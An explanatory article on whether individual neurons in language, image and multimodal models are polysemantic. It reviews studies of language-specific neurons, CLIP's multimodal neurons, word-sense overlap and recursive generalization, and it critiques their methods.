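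A classifier may need several neurons even when none of them is polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers, whom a model could identify by combining one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Similarly, one neuron for a preceding "social" and another for "security" could together detect the phrase. That explanation does not fit their three neurons, which mostly ignored pairs containing only one of the words.

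In early layers of the one-billion-parameter model, the best individual neurons predicted compound words better than the best of a set of random combinations of neurons from the same layer. So the information is at least partly aligned with individual neurons, even though each one also responds to unrelated text.

The experiment does not show that the model uses the sum. A classifier trained by researchers can use a combination of neurons that no later part of the network uses, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing offers limited insight into causes. Cammarata's objection to the car circuit in InceptionV1 applies here too. Answering it would require finding later neurons that combine these three, then showing that changing the sum changes what the model does with "social security".

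Testing a neuron on a wider range of text sometimes shows that researchers chose too narrow a label for it, rather than that it has an unrelated second meaning. One neuron scored above 0.95 in a probe for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its firings. The rest were on section headings.

### Examples from newer models

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, used language models to write several descriptions of each neuron instead of one. Their examples come from Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than Pythia's smallest, with gated neurons:

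| Neuron | What it fires on, according to the descriptions |
|---|---|
| Layer 5, 8893 | The "#" that begins a comment in Python code; the "+" that marks an added line in a record of code changes; unfinished or faulty code |
| Layer 5, 10873 | Brand names and web domains made of joined words, such as "homedepot"; programming names with capitals in the middle |
| Layer 5, 2941 | Common words with altered spelling; irregular strings of characters; unusual runs of vowels or consonants |
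| Layer 5, 12085 | "Rolla", a town in Missouri; towns known for an institution or event; names of towns anywhere |
| Layer 10, 12241 | Instructions to follow in a set order; "combo" for a pairing of two items in a video game; "succession" |
| Layer 20, 7122 | Verbs of necessity or obligation; "is", "be" or "it" in definitions; "be" as a main verb |

Few of these neurons fire on text as unrelated as citations and Korean. Neuron 12085 seems to respond to place names, and neuron 2941 to odd spelling. Even the video-game "combo" and the ordered instructions that excite the same neuron are both combinations of things. Liu and colleagues count such descriptions as separate meanings, but many readers would call them variants of one meaning.

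The descriptions are also not always reliable. According to an early draft, neuron 8893 fired on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. One of the six is that the neuron responds to oddly placed double curly braces. In other examples in the paper, double curly braces highlight the tokens that made a neuron fire for the language model that writes the descriptions. That model may have treated the highlighting as part of the text.

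*DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits, gives three clearer examples of neurons that respond to unrelated text. All three are in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M-IT, a small chat model from Google. Neuron 139 responds to web-page styling code and conversational prose, neuron 331 to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. These neurons' subunits respond to narrower topics, including music releases, cell biology and sports scores.

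*DUNE* also gives automated scores for how well a written description fits each whole neuron: 0.64 for neuron 139, 0.79 for neuron 331 and 0.93 for neuron 543. The score for neuron 543 is surprisingly high, given that it responds to both equations and ordinary prose. A description could score well by naming both kinds of text, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron has one meaning.

Automated descriptions can also miss a meaning. For the Llama neuron that adds "John", Shone and Dunlap note that an existing description of when it fires does not mention John. A second meaning may be too rare to appear in a small sample. Tigges and colleagues report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words are unrelated in meaning but share their last three letters, so whether the neuron counts as mixed depends on whether one compares meaning or spelling.

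### How researchers chose these neurons

One well-documented case is enough to show that mixed neurons exist, but even a long list of cases is weak evidence of how common they are, because researchers rarely choose their examples at random. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found their phrase neurons by searching for neurons that respond to compound words. A search of the same models for neurons that respond to a particular human or programming language found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning.

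Liu and colleagues examined the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer they studied, or about 1.4% of the 14,336 neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. This sample is probably not representative, since a neuron that fires on more text has more opportunities to fire on different kinds of text. The three neurons in *DUNE* are ones for which its automated evaluation had saved descriptions and example passages.

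Among these cases, the closest to an unselected sample is a set of plots by Gurnee and colleagues for neuron 0 in layer 1 of all seven Pythia models. They seem to have picked it for its number rather than its behaviour, and it responded to a mixture of phrases in every model. That suggests such mixtures are not hard to find in this layer, but seven neurons from the same layer are far too few to estimate what percentage of a whole model's neurons respond this way.

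## Do single neurons mix languages, scripts and modalities?

A neuron can fire in several languages without being polysemantic. For example, one that fires on the English "dog", the Spanish "perro" and a photograph of a dog responds to one concept in different forms. But a neuron might instead fire on unrelated content, such as English text about dogs and Spanish text about taxes. Recording only the languages in which each neuron fires would not distinguish these two cases.

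A simple test is to translate the input or change its medium, and see whether the neuron still responds to the same concept. The table shows the expected results for four invented neurons. One responds to dogs, one to both English text about dogs and Hindi text about taxes, one to Hindi, and one to Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

| Input | Dogs | Mixture | Hindi | Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
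| English text about dogs | fires | fires | – | – |
| The same text in Hindi | fires | – | fires | fires |
| The same Hindi in Latin letters | fires | – | fires | – |
| Hindi text about taxes | – | fires | fires | fires |
| Photograph of a dog | fires | – | – | – |

Only the mixture is polysemantic in the strict sense. The text about taxes is a control for neurons that fire on everything, since they would also fire on every translation. The neuron that responds to both Korean and HTTP requests would probably fail the test, because translating a Korean news story into English removes the Korean, and nothing else in the story activates the neuron.

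Some cases would still be open to dispute. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends partly on whether one counts closely related idioms from two languages as the same thing.

### Scoring how unevenly a neuron fires

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that fire mainly in one or two languages. They ran language models on Wikipedia text in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, with 100 million tokens for each. For every neuron, they measured p_k, the fraction of tokens in language k on which it was active, and rescaled these fractions to add up to 1:

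q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_L)

They then calculated the entropy of the result, which they call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

LAPE = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + … + q_L log q_L)

A low score means that a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. Suppose there are three languages and a neuron is active on 54% of French tokens, 3% of Spanish and 3% of Chinese. The rescaled values are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is 0.39, using natural logarithms. A neuron active on 54% of tokens in each of French and Spanish, but never on Chinese, scores 0.69. A neuron equally active in all three scores 1.10, the maximum, whether it fires on half of all tokens or one in a thousand.

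Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required each neuron to be active on a large fraction of tokens in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the threshold was 51.5%, and about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons qualified as language-specific. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. These counts add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belonged to about one and a half languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their language-specific neurons, perhaps because the two languages have some characters in common.

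The 1% cut-off is a choice, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried values from 1% to 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to programming languages, warns that it depends heavily on the thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron with a low enough score can count as specific to several languages at once.

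*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) instead compares the number of neurons that matter in every language studied with the number that matter in only one. That ratio also depends on which languages are studied. Adding a language can shrink the shared group but not enlarge it, because a shared neuron must matter in every language.

The score depends only on how often a neuron fires in each language, not on what it fires on. A neuron that responds to dogs in both English and Spanish would have the same score as one that responds to dogs in English and taxes in Spanish, if their firing rates matched in each language. The activity requirement also excludes most neurons with narrow meanings. A neuron that fires on more than half of all French tokens probably responds to something as common as the language itself, while a neuron for a single French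 idiom would fire too rarely to qualify.

In gated models such as LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its gate was open, however slightly. This ignores the second input product, which determines the sign of the activation. A neuron could therefore activate positively in French and negatively in Spanish, with opposite effects on the residual stream, and both would count as the same activity.

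### Switching off language neurons

Tang and colleagues then set the activations of each language's neurons to zero. In LLaMA-2, BLOOM and several other models, this mainly worsened predictions of text in the language concerned. They also asked the largest LLaMA-2 model open-ended questions in each language, and GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
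|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons hurt French answers almost as much as switching off the French ones did, so the Spanish set matters to more than one language. But the experiment removed thousands of neurons at a time, so it can't show whether single neurons serve both languages. The set could instead contain some neurons for Spanish and others for things common to both languages.

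One of the model's answers suggests that some of the Chinese neurons control the form of the text more than its content. With these neurons turned off, the model still wrote about climbing Mount Everest in reply to a question in Simplified Chinese, but it used Traditional characters, inserted an English sentence, and spelled the mountain's name partly in Latin letters.

Turning neurons up also changed the language of the answers. The model originally answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When the researchers raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, it did so 99% of the time.

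*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) divides neurons into language-specific, language-related (shared by some languages) and general ones. Switching off a language's specific and related neurons together did more damage than switching off only the specific ones. Switching off more neurons usually does more damage anyway, but switching off one language's related neurons had no significant effect on other languages. The paper attributes this to the related neurons being spread fairly evenly over many other languages, so no single language loses much.

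### Changing the script

A neuron that fires on Hindi might respond to the language or just to its script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested which by rewriting sentences in Latin letters. They used two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and languages written in Cyrillic, Devanagari, Chinese characters and other scripts.

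They used LAPE to select one set of neurons for the original text and another for the romanized version. They then compared the sets with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index was typically below 0.3 between the romanized and original-script versions of a language, and close to zero between romanized text and English. So romanized text activated mostly different language neurons from the original script, and almost entirely different ones from English. The separation persisted in larger models that handled romanized text better.

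Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is too strong for index values near 0.3. If two sets of 100 neurons shared 46, the index would be 46/154, or about 0.30, and nearly half of each set would respond to the language in both scripts.

Romanization also changes how a model splits words into tokens, so different neurons should fire in the first few layers. But even around the ninth layer of the smallest Llama model, where the overlap between the neurons for original and romanized text peaked, it was only about 0.3. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. Languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, often had an overlap above 0.7 between the original and shuffled text. Most of these neurons therefore seem to respond to characters or common tokens rather than grammar.

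This makes "Hindi neuron" a poor label for many of them but does not make them polysemantic. A neuron that responds to Devanagari has one meaning, and should also fire on Marathi and Nepali, which use the same script. The experiment also leaves out the neurons most likely to respond to the same concept across scripts. A dog neuron that fires equally often in every language has a high LAPE score, so this method would not select it.

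### Facts that cross languages

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only English prompts to identify neurons that matter for a particular kind of fact, then translates the prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Switching off 3,000 such neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on that kind of fact in nearly all of these languages.

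Here the effect persists when the concept is translated, at least for a large group of neurons. The evidence is weaker for Chinese and Japanese, where the model was already bad at answering the questions. Those are also the only two of the languages with a different script, so they would have been the most informative.

The paper's explanation is that the model's middle layers convert text from many languages into a shared form closer to English. If so, a neuron in those layers could be used for several languages without itself detecting words in any of them. But an effect from 3,000 neurons doesn't show that any one of them responds to the same fact in all six languages.

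### A person in photographs, drawings and words

Neurons in image models can also respond to writing. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the image side of the image-and-text model CLIP. Their most famous example is a neuron that fires on photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

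Another neuron responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and written slogans. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. It would be polysemantic if Pence counted as a second meaning, but most people would consider the two meanings closely related.

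These neurons can respond to the same phrase in several languages. One that responds to an image of the words "Thank you" also responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although CLIP's training data was filtered to be English. But Goh and colleagues found no neuron that responded to the meaning of words in a non-Latin script. Images of Arabic or Chinese writing instead activated neurons for the corresponding region of the world.

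CLIP's association between words and objects affects how it classifies images. When researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, the model classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. A neuron that responds to both an object and its name may have one sensible meaning and still cause mistakes, because the text on a picture may not describe what is in it.

Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%.

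Some of the polysemantic neurons had oddly linked meanings. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The written names begin with the same letters, but nothing in a photograph of Philadelphia would suggest the Philippines. Other neurons combined Christmas with "ass", and actors with velociraptors.

Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined". The concepts overlap in one form, such as spelling, but the neuron also responds to each concept in other forms, where they have nothing in common. They suggested that the overlap might be left over from early training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words, or might help the network store more concepts, but they could not rule out coincidence. Cammarata now treats such cases as early evidence for "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect offshoots of what it already detects.

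Testing a neuron in a different medium can therefore make it look more mixed. Photographs alone would not reveal the spelling that connects the Philadelphia neuron's meanings, and with written names alone, one might mistake it for a detector of the letters "Phil". Testing it requires both kinds of image, and the photographs would still count as unrelated if they had to share a subject.

### From a neuron's effects to words

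Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, described CLIP neurons by what they do to the output. They used a version whose image side is a 12-layer transformer. A neuron's direct contribution to its output is negligible, and ablation can understate the neuron's role. They therefore measured the part of its effect that reaches the output through later attention heads:

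effect = sum over heads h and patches i of a_i × A_h,i × v_h

Here a_i is the neuron's activation on patch i of the image, and A_h,i is the weight that attention head h gives to that patch. The vector v_h depends only on the neuron and the head, so it is the same for every image.

Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the researchers could approximate that effect by a single direction in CLIP's output space. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so they could also write this direction as a weighted sum of text descriptions. They selected these automatically from about 28,000 image descriptions or from the 30,000 most common English words. The table gives some of the texts with the largest positive weights for three neurons in layer 9:

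| Neuron | Image descriptions | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snow; extreme weather; a holiday service | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 2137 | A lime garnish; sweets in glass jars; a melting ice lolly | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | A stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. The images with the largest effects also contain different kinds of objects, so the variety does not come only from the text descriptions.

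But some of these examples are more mixed than others. Most of the texts for neuron 4 could be grouped under winter, and most of those for neuron 2137 under sweet food and drinks. Even yachts, limousines and convertibles could all count as expensive transport, though the dog's neck folds would not fit.

The length of a neuron's list is not evidence of polysemanticity either, because the researchers fixed the number of texts in advance. They needed 128 per neuron to bring the model close to its original accuracy. A single broad concept could account for many of these if the available descriptions covered only specific examples of it.

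Later attention heads may separate some of a neuron's meanings. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) split the effects of neurons in another version of CLIP by the attention head they passed through. Only a small fraction of neuron-head pairs contributed much to the output. Some represented narrower concepts than the whole neuron, although these pairs could also be polysemantic.

### Pictures in a text-only model

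CLIP learns from images and captions together, so one would expect its neurons to connect them. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found similar neurons in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They studied a system that joins GPT-J to BEIT, a network trained only on images. A single layer of weights converts BEIT's output into vectors that GPT-J receives in place of tokens. This layer is trained on captioned pictures while GPT-J's weights stay fixed.

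The researchers first checked whether this connecting layer already translated pictures into words. They found the tokens closest to each vector and measured how well they matched the picture. The score was 19.17, against 19.22 for random vectors, so the translation had to take place inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, they estimated how much each one contributed to the first noun in the caption:

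g = Z × (∂y / ∂Z)

Here Z is the neuron's value on the last image patch, and y is the model's score for the noun. Each neuron's output vector was then used to find the words it promoted. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 fires on parts of pictures that show horses, and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

Switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons reduced the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, so 6,400 neurons is about 1.4% of the total.

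This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the neurons to describe pictures, but only part of the test for a shared concept. Schwettmann and colleagues compared the pictures that excite a neuron with the words it promotes, not with the text that excites it, so the horse neuron might fire on text about horses or on something quite different. They also described only the neurons whose promoted tokens were mostly English words, which left out half of the high-scoring ones.

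### Neurons in models that take both images and text

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, recorded responses to pictures and text in LLaVA 1.5, a chat model that accepts both. They used 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that most excited each of its 352,256 neurons. For each example, they recorded whether the neuron fired strongly on the image, the text, both or neither. If more than 80% of a neuron's examples were of one kind, they could assign it to that kind with some confidence:

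| What the neuron fired on | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Text only | 14.2% |
| Both image and text | 5.5% |
| Image only | 5.4% |
| Neither, at the required strength | 5.7% |

The neurons that fired on both images and text usually responded to the same concept in each. One fired on doughnuts in a picture and on the word for them in the picture's description. Another fired on zebras in a picture and on words for what the zebras were doing, such as "walking" and "standing".

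However, these four groups add up to only 30.8%. The other 69% did not respond consistently enough to belong to any group, and the researchers' definitions could place many polysemantic neurons there. Suppose a neuron fired on pictures of doughnuts and on text about railways. A picture of doughnuts rarely comes with a description of a railway, so the neuron's strongest examples would be a mixture of image-only and text-only responses. It would not count as responding to both, even though it does. The concepts in the 5.5% therefore match partly because the researchers used pictures with their own descriptions.

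A better test would measure each neuron's response to pictures and text separately, with both related and unrelated subjects. The Neuron Lens database, released in October 2026, extends the comparison to sound. Its creators report that thousands of neurons in Google's Gemma 4 12B fire for the same concept in text, images and sound. Finding out how many of these neurons are monosemantic would also require checking what else they fire on in each medium.

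## Do the inputs that share a neuron have something in common after all?

Inputs on different subjects can share the property that makes a neuron fire. In an image network, this could be a shape, such as the V that Cammarata proposes for the cat-and-car neuron. In a language model, the simplest possibility is a word with two meanings. A neuron that fires on passages about lenders and on passages about riversides may only be responding to the word "bank".

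It is also easy to conclude wrongly that a neuron responds to a single subject, because its strongest examples may share that subject only because of which texts researchers searched.

### One word with two meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, measured how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from shared words. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the meanings of words, and selected 407 nouns and verbs that each have two clearly different meanings. They then compared four kinds of sentence pairs, shown here for "bank":

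| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and a synonym | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons on the last token of the word. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sentences' activations, averaged it over all pairs of each kind, and combined the averages into a "lexical contribution ratio":

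R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

S_word is the average similarity of sentences that share only the word, S_meaning is the average for sentences that share only the meaning, and so on. R is positive if a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. If a shared word adds W to the similarity, a shared meaning adds M, and sharing both adds W + M, then R = (W − M) / (W + M). If R is 0.5, a shared word adds three times as much as a shared meaning, and if R is 1, a shared meaning adds nothing.

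A shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning in all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, a version of LLaMA-2, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. R was 0.45, so a shared word added about 2.6 times as much similarity as a shared meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which means a shared word added more than six times as much similarity as a shared meaning in the first layer and less than twice as much in the last.

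Some of this overlap is unavoidable. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so if a sentence begins "The bank", nothing before the word indicates which meaning it has. Every "bank" also enters the model as the same token vector. When Ait Hou and Hwa calculated R for these vectors, before any layer had changed them, they got 0.713 for GPT-2. R rises slightly in the first layer, to 0.735. They take this as evidence that the neurons amplify the effect of the word, but R is below 0.713 in every later layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, which read the words on both sides, R is below its starting value even in the first layer. It seems more likely that models start from the word and partly separate its meanings from layer to layer.

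### Which neurons respond to "bank"?

Overlap across a whole layer does not show what any one neuron does. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore compared each neuron's average activation on sentences with meaning A and on sentences with meaning B:

d = |mean_A − mean_B| / standard deviation

For example, suppose a neuron's average activation on "bank" is 4.0 in sentences about money and 3.9 in sentences about rivers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then d is 0.2, and the neuron is "sense-blind", their term for fairly active neurons with d below 0.5. If the averages were 4.0 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1, d would be 3 and the neuron would be "sense-selective", which requires d above 2. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

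Ablating the neurons selective for the financial meaning of "bank" made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions, but not at predicting sentences about riverbanks. Ablating the neurons that didn't distinguish between the word's meanings had a negligible effect on both.

The averages over 53 words are less clear. Ablating the neurons for meaning A raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning. For meaning B, the increase was 2.62. But ablating the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 on the meaning A sentences and 0.32 on the meaning B sentences, so the 0.55 increase could easily be noise, while the 2.62 increase is more convincing.

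A sense-blind neuron does not necessarily detect a particular word, either. A neuron that fires on all nouns would respond equally to both meanings of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ambiguity in sparse autoencoders, where 18% to 36% of the dictionary entries active for their test words did not distinguish the words' two meanings. Their main example is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes the form of words, but an entry that responds so broadly can't be detecting any particular word.

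They handled this problem better for neurons. They looked for neurons that fired reliably on one word and more strongly on it than on others, without using the labelled meanings. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

### How many mixed neurons does this explain?

When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word. This figure applies only to words with several meanings, so it is not an estimate for ordinary text. They also designed a correction that lowers the scores of neurons that are word detectors. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified only 6.5% of flagged neurons in layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across all layers.

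One reason for the gap is that a neuron can respond to two meanings of one word and also to something else. Suppose a neuron fires on four sentences containing "bank" and one containing "kick". Six of the ten possible pairs of these sentences, or 60%, share the word "bank", but the neuron still responds to two unrelated words. The correction is also deliberately cautious. It considers only the 50 best detectors for each word, so the true share could be higher.

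The best-known mixed neuron in a language model responds to academic citations and Korean text, which rarely have a word in common, so shared words cannot explain it. It is also debatable whether a "bank" neuron has one meaning. The LessWrong post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* imagines a culture with separate concepts for gates for people and gates for vehicles. Someone from that culture might think the English word "gate" has two meanings. All gates have something in common, however, whereas the two kinds of bank share only a name. A neuron that detects the name does one simple thing, but its activation does not show whether the text is about money or rivers.

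### When the next word is what they share

Language models predict the next token, so a neuron may fire on very different texts because the same word is likely to follow them. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to fire in several unrelated contexts. In many of these, the next word turned out to be "boat". The tool used to describe the neuron missed this because it used only the text before each firing.

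These invented fragments show how that could happen:

- "Whatever floats your"
- "There's no need to rock the"
- "We're all in the same"
- "By the time we applied, we had missed the"

All four fragments usually continue with "boat", but someone who read only the fragments might describe the neuron as responding to personal taste, caution, solidarity and lateness.

The neuron can respond only to whatever makes the next word likely, not to the word itself. If the explanation is right, the neuron should also fire where "boat" would fit but the writer chose another word, and its output vector should make "boat" more likely. A researcher would also need to check how often "boat" follows when the neuron doesn't fire, since a common word could follow many of the neuron's firings by chance.

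Inputs that share a next word don't always share a topic. "John comes next" concisely describes the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found, but, as with the "bank" neuron, we can't tell the topic from this neuron alone, which in this case could be hacking or religion.

### Neurons that grow

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to inputs related to those it already detects, and then to inputs related to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and finally "do it yourself", which "diy" stands for. The sequence "iy" does not appear in "do it yourself", so the two would seem unrelated without the middle step.

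Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that might start by recognising rapeseed flowers. It might then come to respond to other yellow things because of their colour, to balls because they are round, to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

On this account, each input has something in common with another, but they may not all share anything. Such a neuron is still polysemantic under the usual definition, because some of its features appear unrelated. The disagreement is about why those features share a neuron. Under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's meanings would reveal little about the rest. If neurons instead acquire meanings in small steps, a researcher who knows one meaning can look for others close to it.

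Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least understandable neurons he could find. He reports that they were spreading into "reasonable, adjacent territory". Older work by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), offers some independent support. They tracked six neurons while an image network learned to classify scenes. Two first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes.

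They also took a network trained to recognise objects and continued training it on scenes. In its last convolutional layer, 117 of the 256 neurons changed the concept they matched best. The researchers judged what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concepts | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

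One neuron's best match changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Such changes suggest that neurons tend to switch to things that look similar. But Zhou and colleagues recorded only the best match at each point, so a neuron may have replaced its old meaning rather than added a second one. They also do not report how often two randomly chosen concepts would have a similar shape, texture or colour. With four kinds of similarity to choose from, a person could probably find a similarity in many random pairs.

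### What would count against this account

This is a bigger problem for longer chains, because a few plausible steps can link almost any two things. The neuron that fires on citations, HTTP requests, Korean text and English dialogue is an example. Citations often include web addresses, and so do HTTP requests. Many authors have Korean surnames, which could link citations to Korean text. Dialogue contains quotation marks, and so do the titles in many citations. This chain is easy to construct without knowing anything about how the neuron developed, so its plausibility is very weak evidence for it.

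Several tests could show that a chain is wrong:

- **Order:** Researchers can save copies of a model during training and test the neuron in each. If it responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", it did not get there through "diy".
- **Missing links:** They could train another model on text from which they had removed "diy". If its "iy" neurons acquired "do it yourself" just as often, "diy" would not be the reason.
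- **Blind comparison:** They could give judges real pairs of meanings from single neurons, mixed with false pairs that combine meanings from different neurons. If the judges found equally convincing chains for both, their chains would not be evidence of growth.
- **Co-occurrence:** Superposition works best for features that rarely appear together, while neighbouring ideas such as "diy" and "do it yourself" often appear in the same texts. If the meanings that share a neuron appeared together less often than random pairs do, that would favour superposition.

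Cammarata's observations during training are evidence about the order in which neurons acquire their meanings. It helps that he followed neurons that seemed especially hard to understand, but he decided for himself which new meanings were close enough to count as adjacent, so a blind comparison would still be useful.

Recursive generalization also doesn't have to explain every case. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They classify a neuron's firings mainly by the role those firings play in the network, and treat similarity between the texts that trigger them as secondary.

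### One neuron, three datasets

The opposite error is to find a single meaning where there are several. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

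Each list on its own suggests a clear meaning. Neuron 221 was not unusual. In a random sample of neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. As with residual stream coordinates, there is less reason to expect each of these numbers to line up with a single meaning than there is for MLP neurons, so the results may not apply equally to both.

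Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the first was the neuron's activation. Quora questions about songs might lie near (9, 5) and Wikipedia sentences about historical events near (9, −5), while all other sentences have lower activations. The sentences that activate the neuron most would then all be about songs in Quora and all about historical events in Wikipedia, although the activation is the same in both cases.

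Merging the datasets would not always reveal the mixture. The researchers compared the range of a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with the range of its ten highest in another, and the two overlapped only 38% of the time. When the ranges don't overlap, the ten sentences that activate the neuron most in the merged set all come from the same dataset.

Some patterns did hold more widely. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of each common word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the relationships in any one dataset did not hold in all the others.

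### Are neurons any clearer than random directions?

If almost any direction in a network's activations seems to have a meaning, a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is not evidence that the neuron is special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether random directions seem to have a meaning in two image networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on photographs. They ranked images by a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in a layer, instead of by one neuron's activation.

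The images that ranked highest for random directions looked as coherent as those that most excited single neurons. For example, the top digits for one neuron had a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction had a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents. However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest scores.

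Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion by checking a whole dataset of images in which people had outlined or labelled examples of 1,197 concepts, such as "car", "wood" and "striped". For each neuron, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these with each concept's regions using the Jaccard index, here the area in both regions divided by the area in either.

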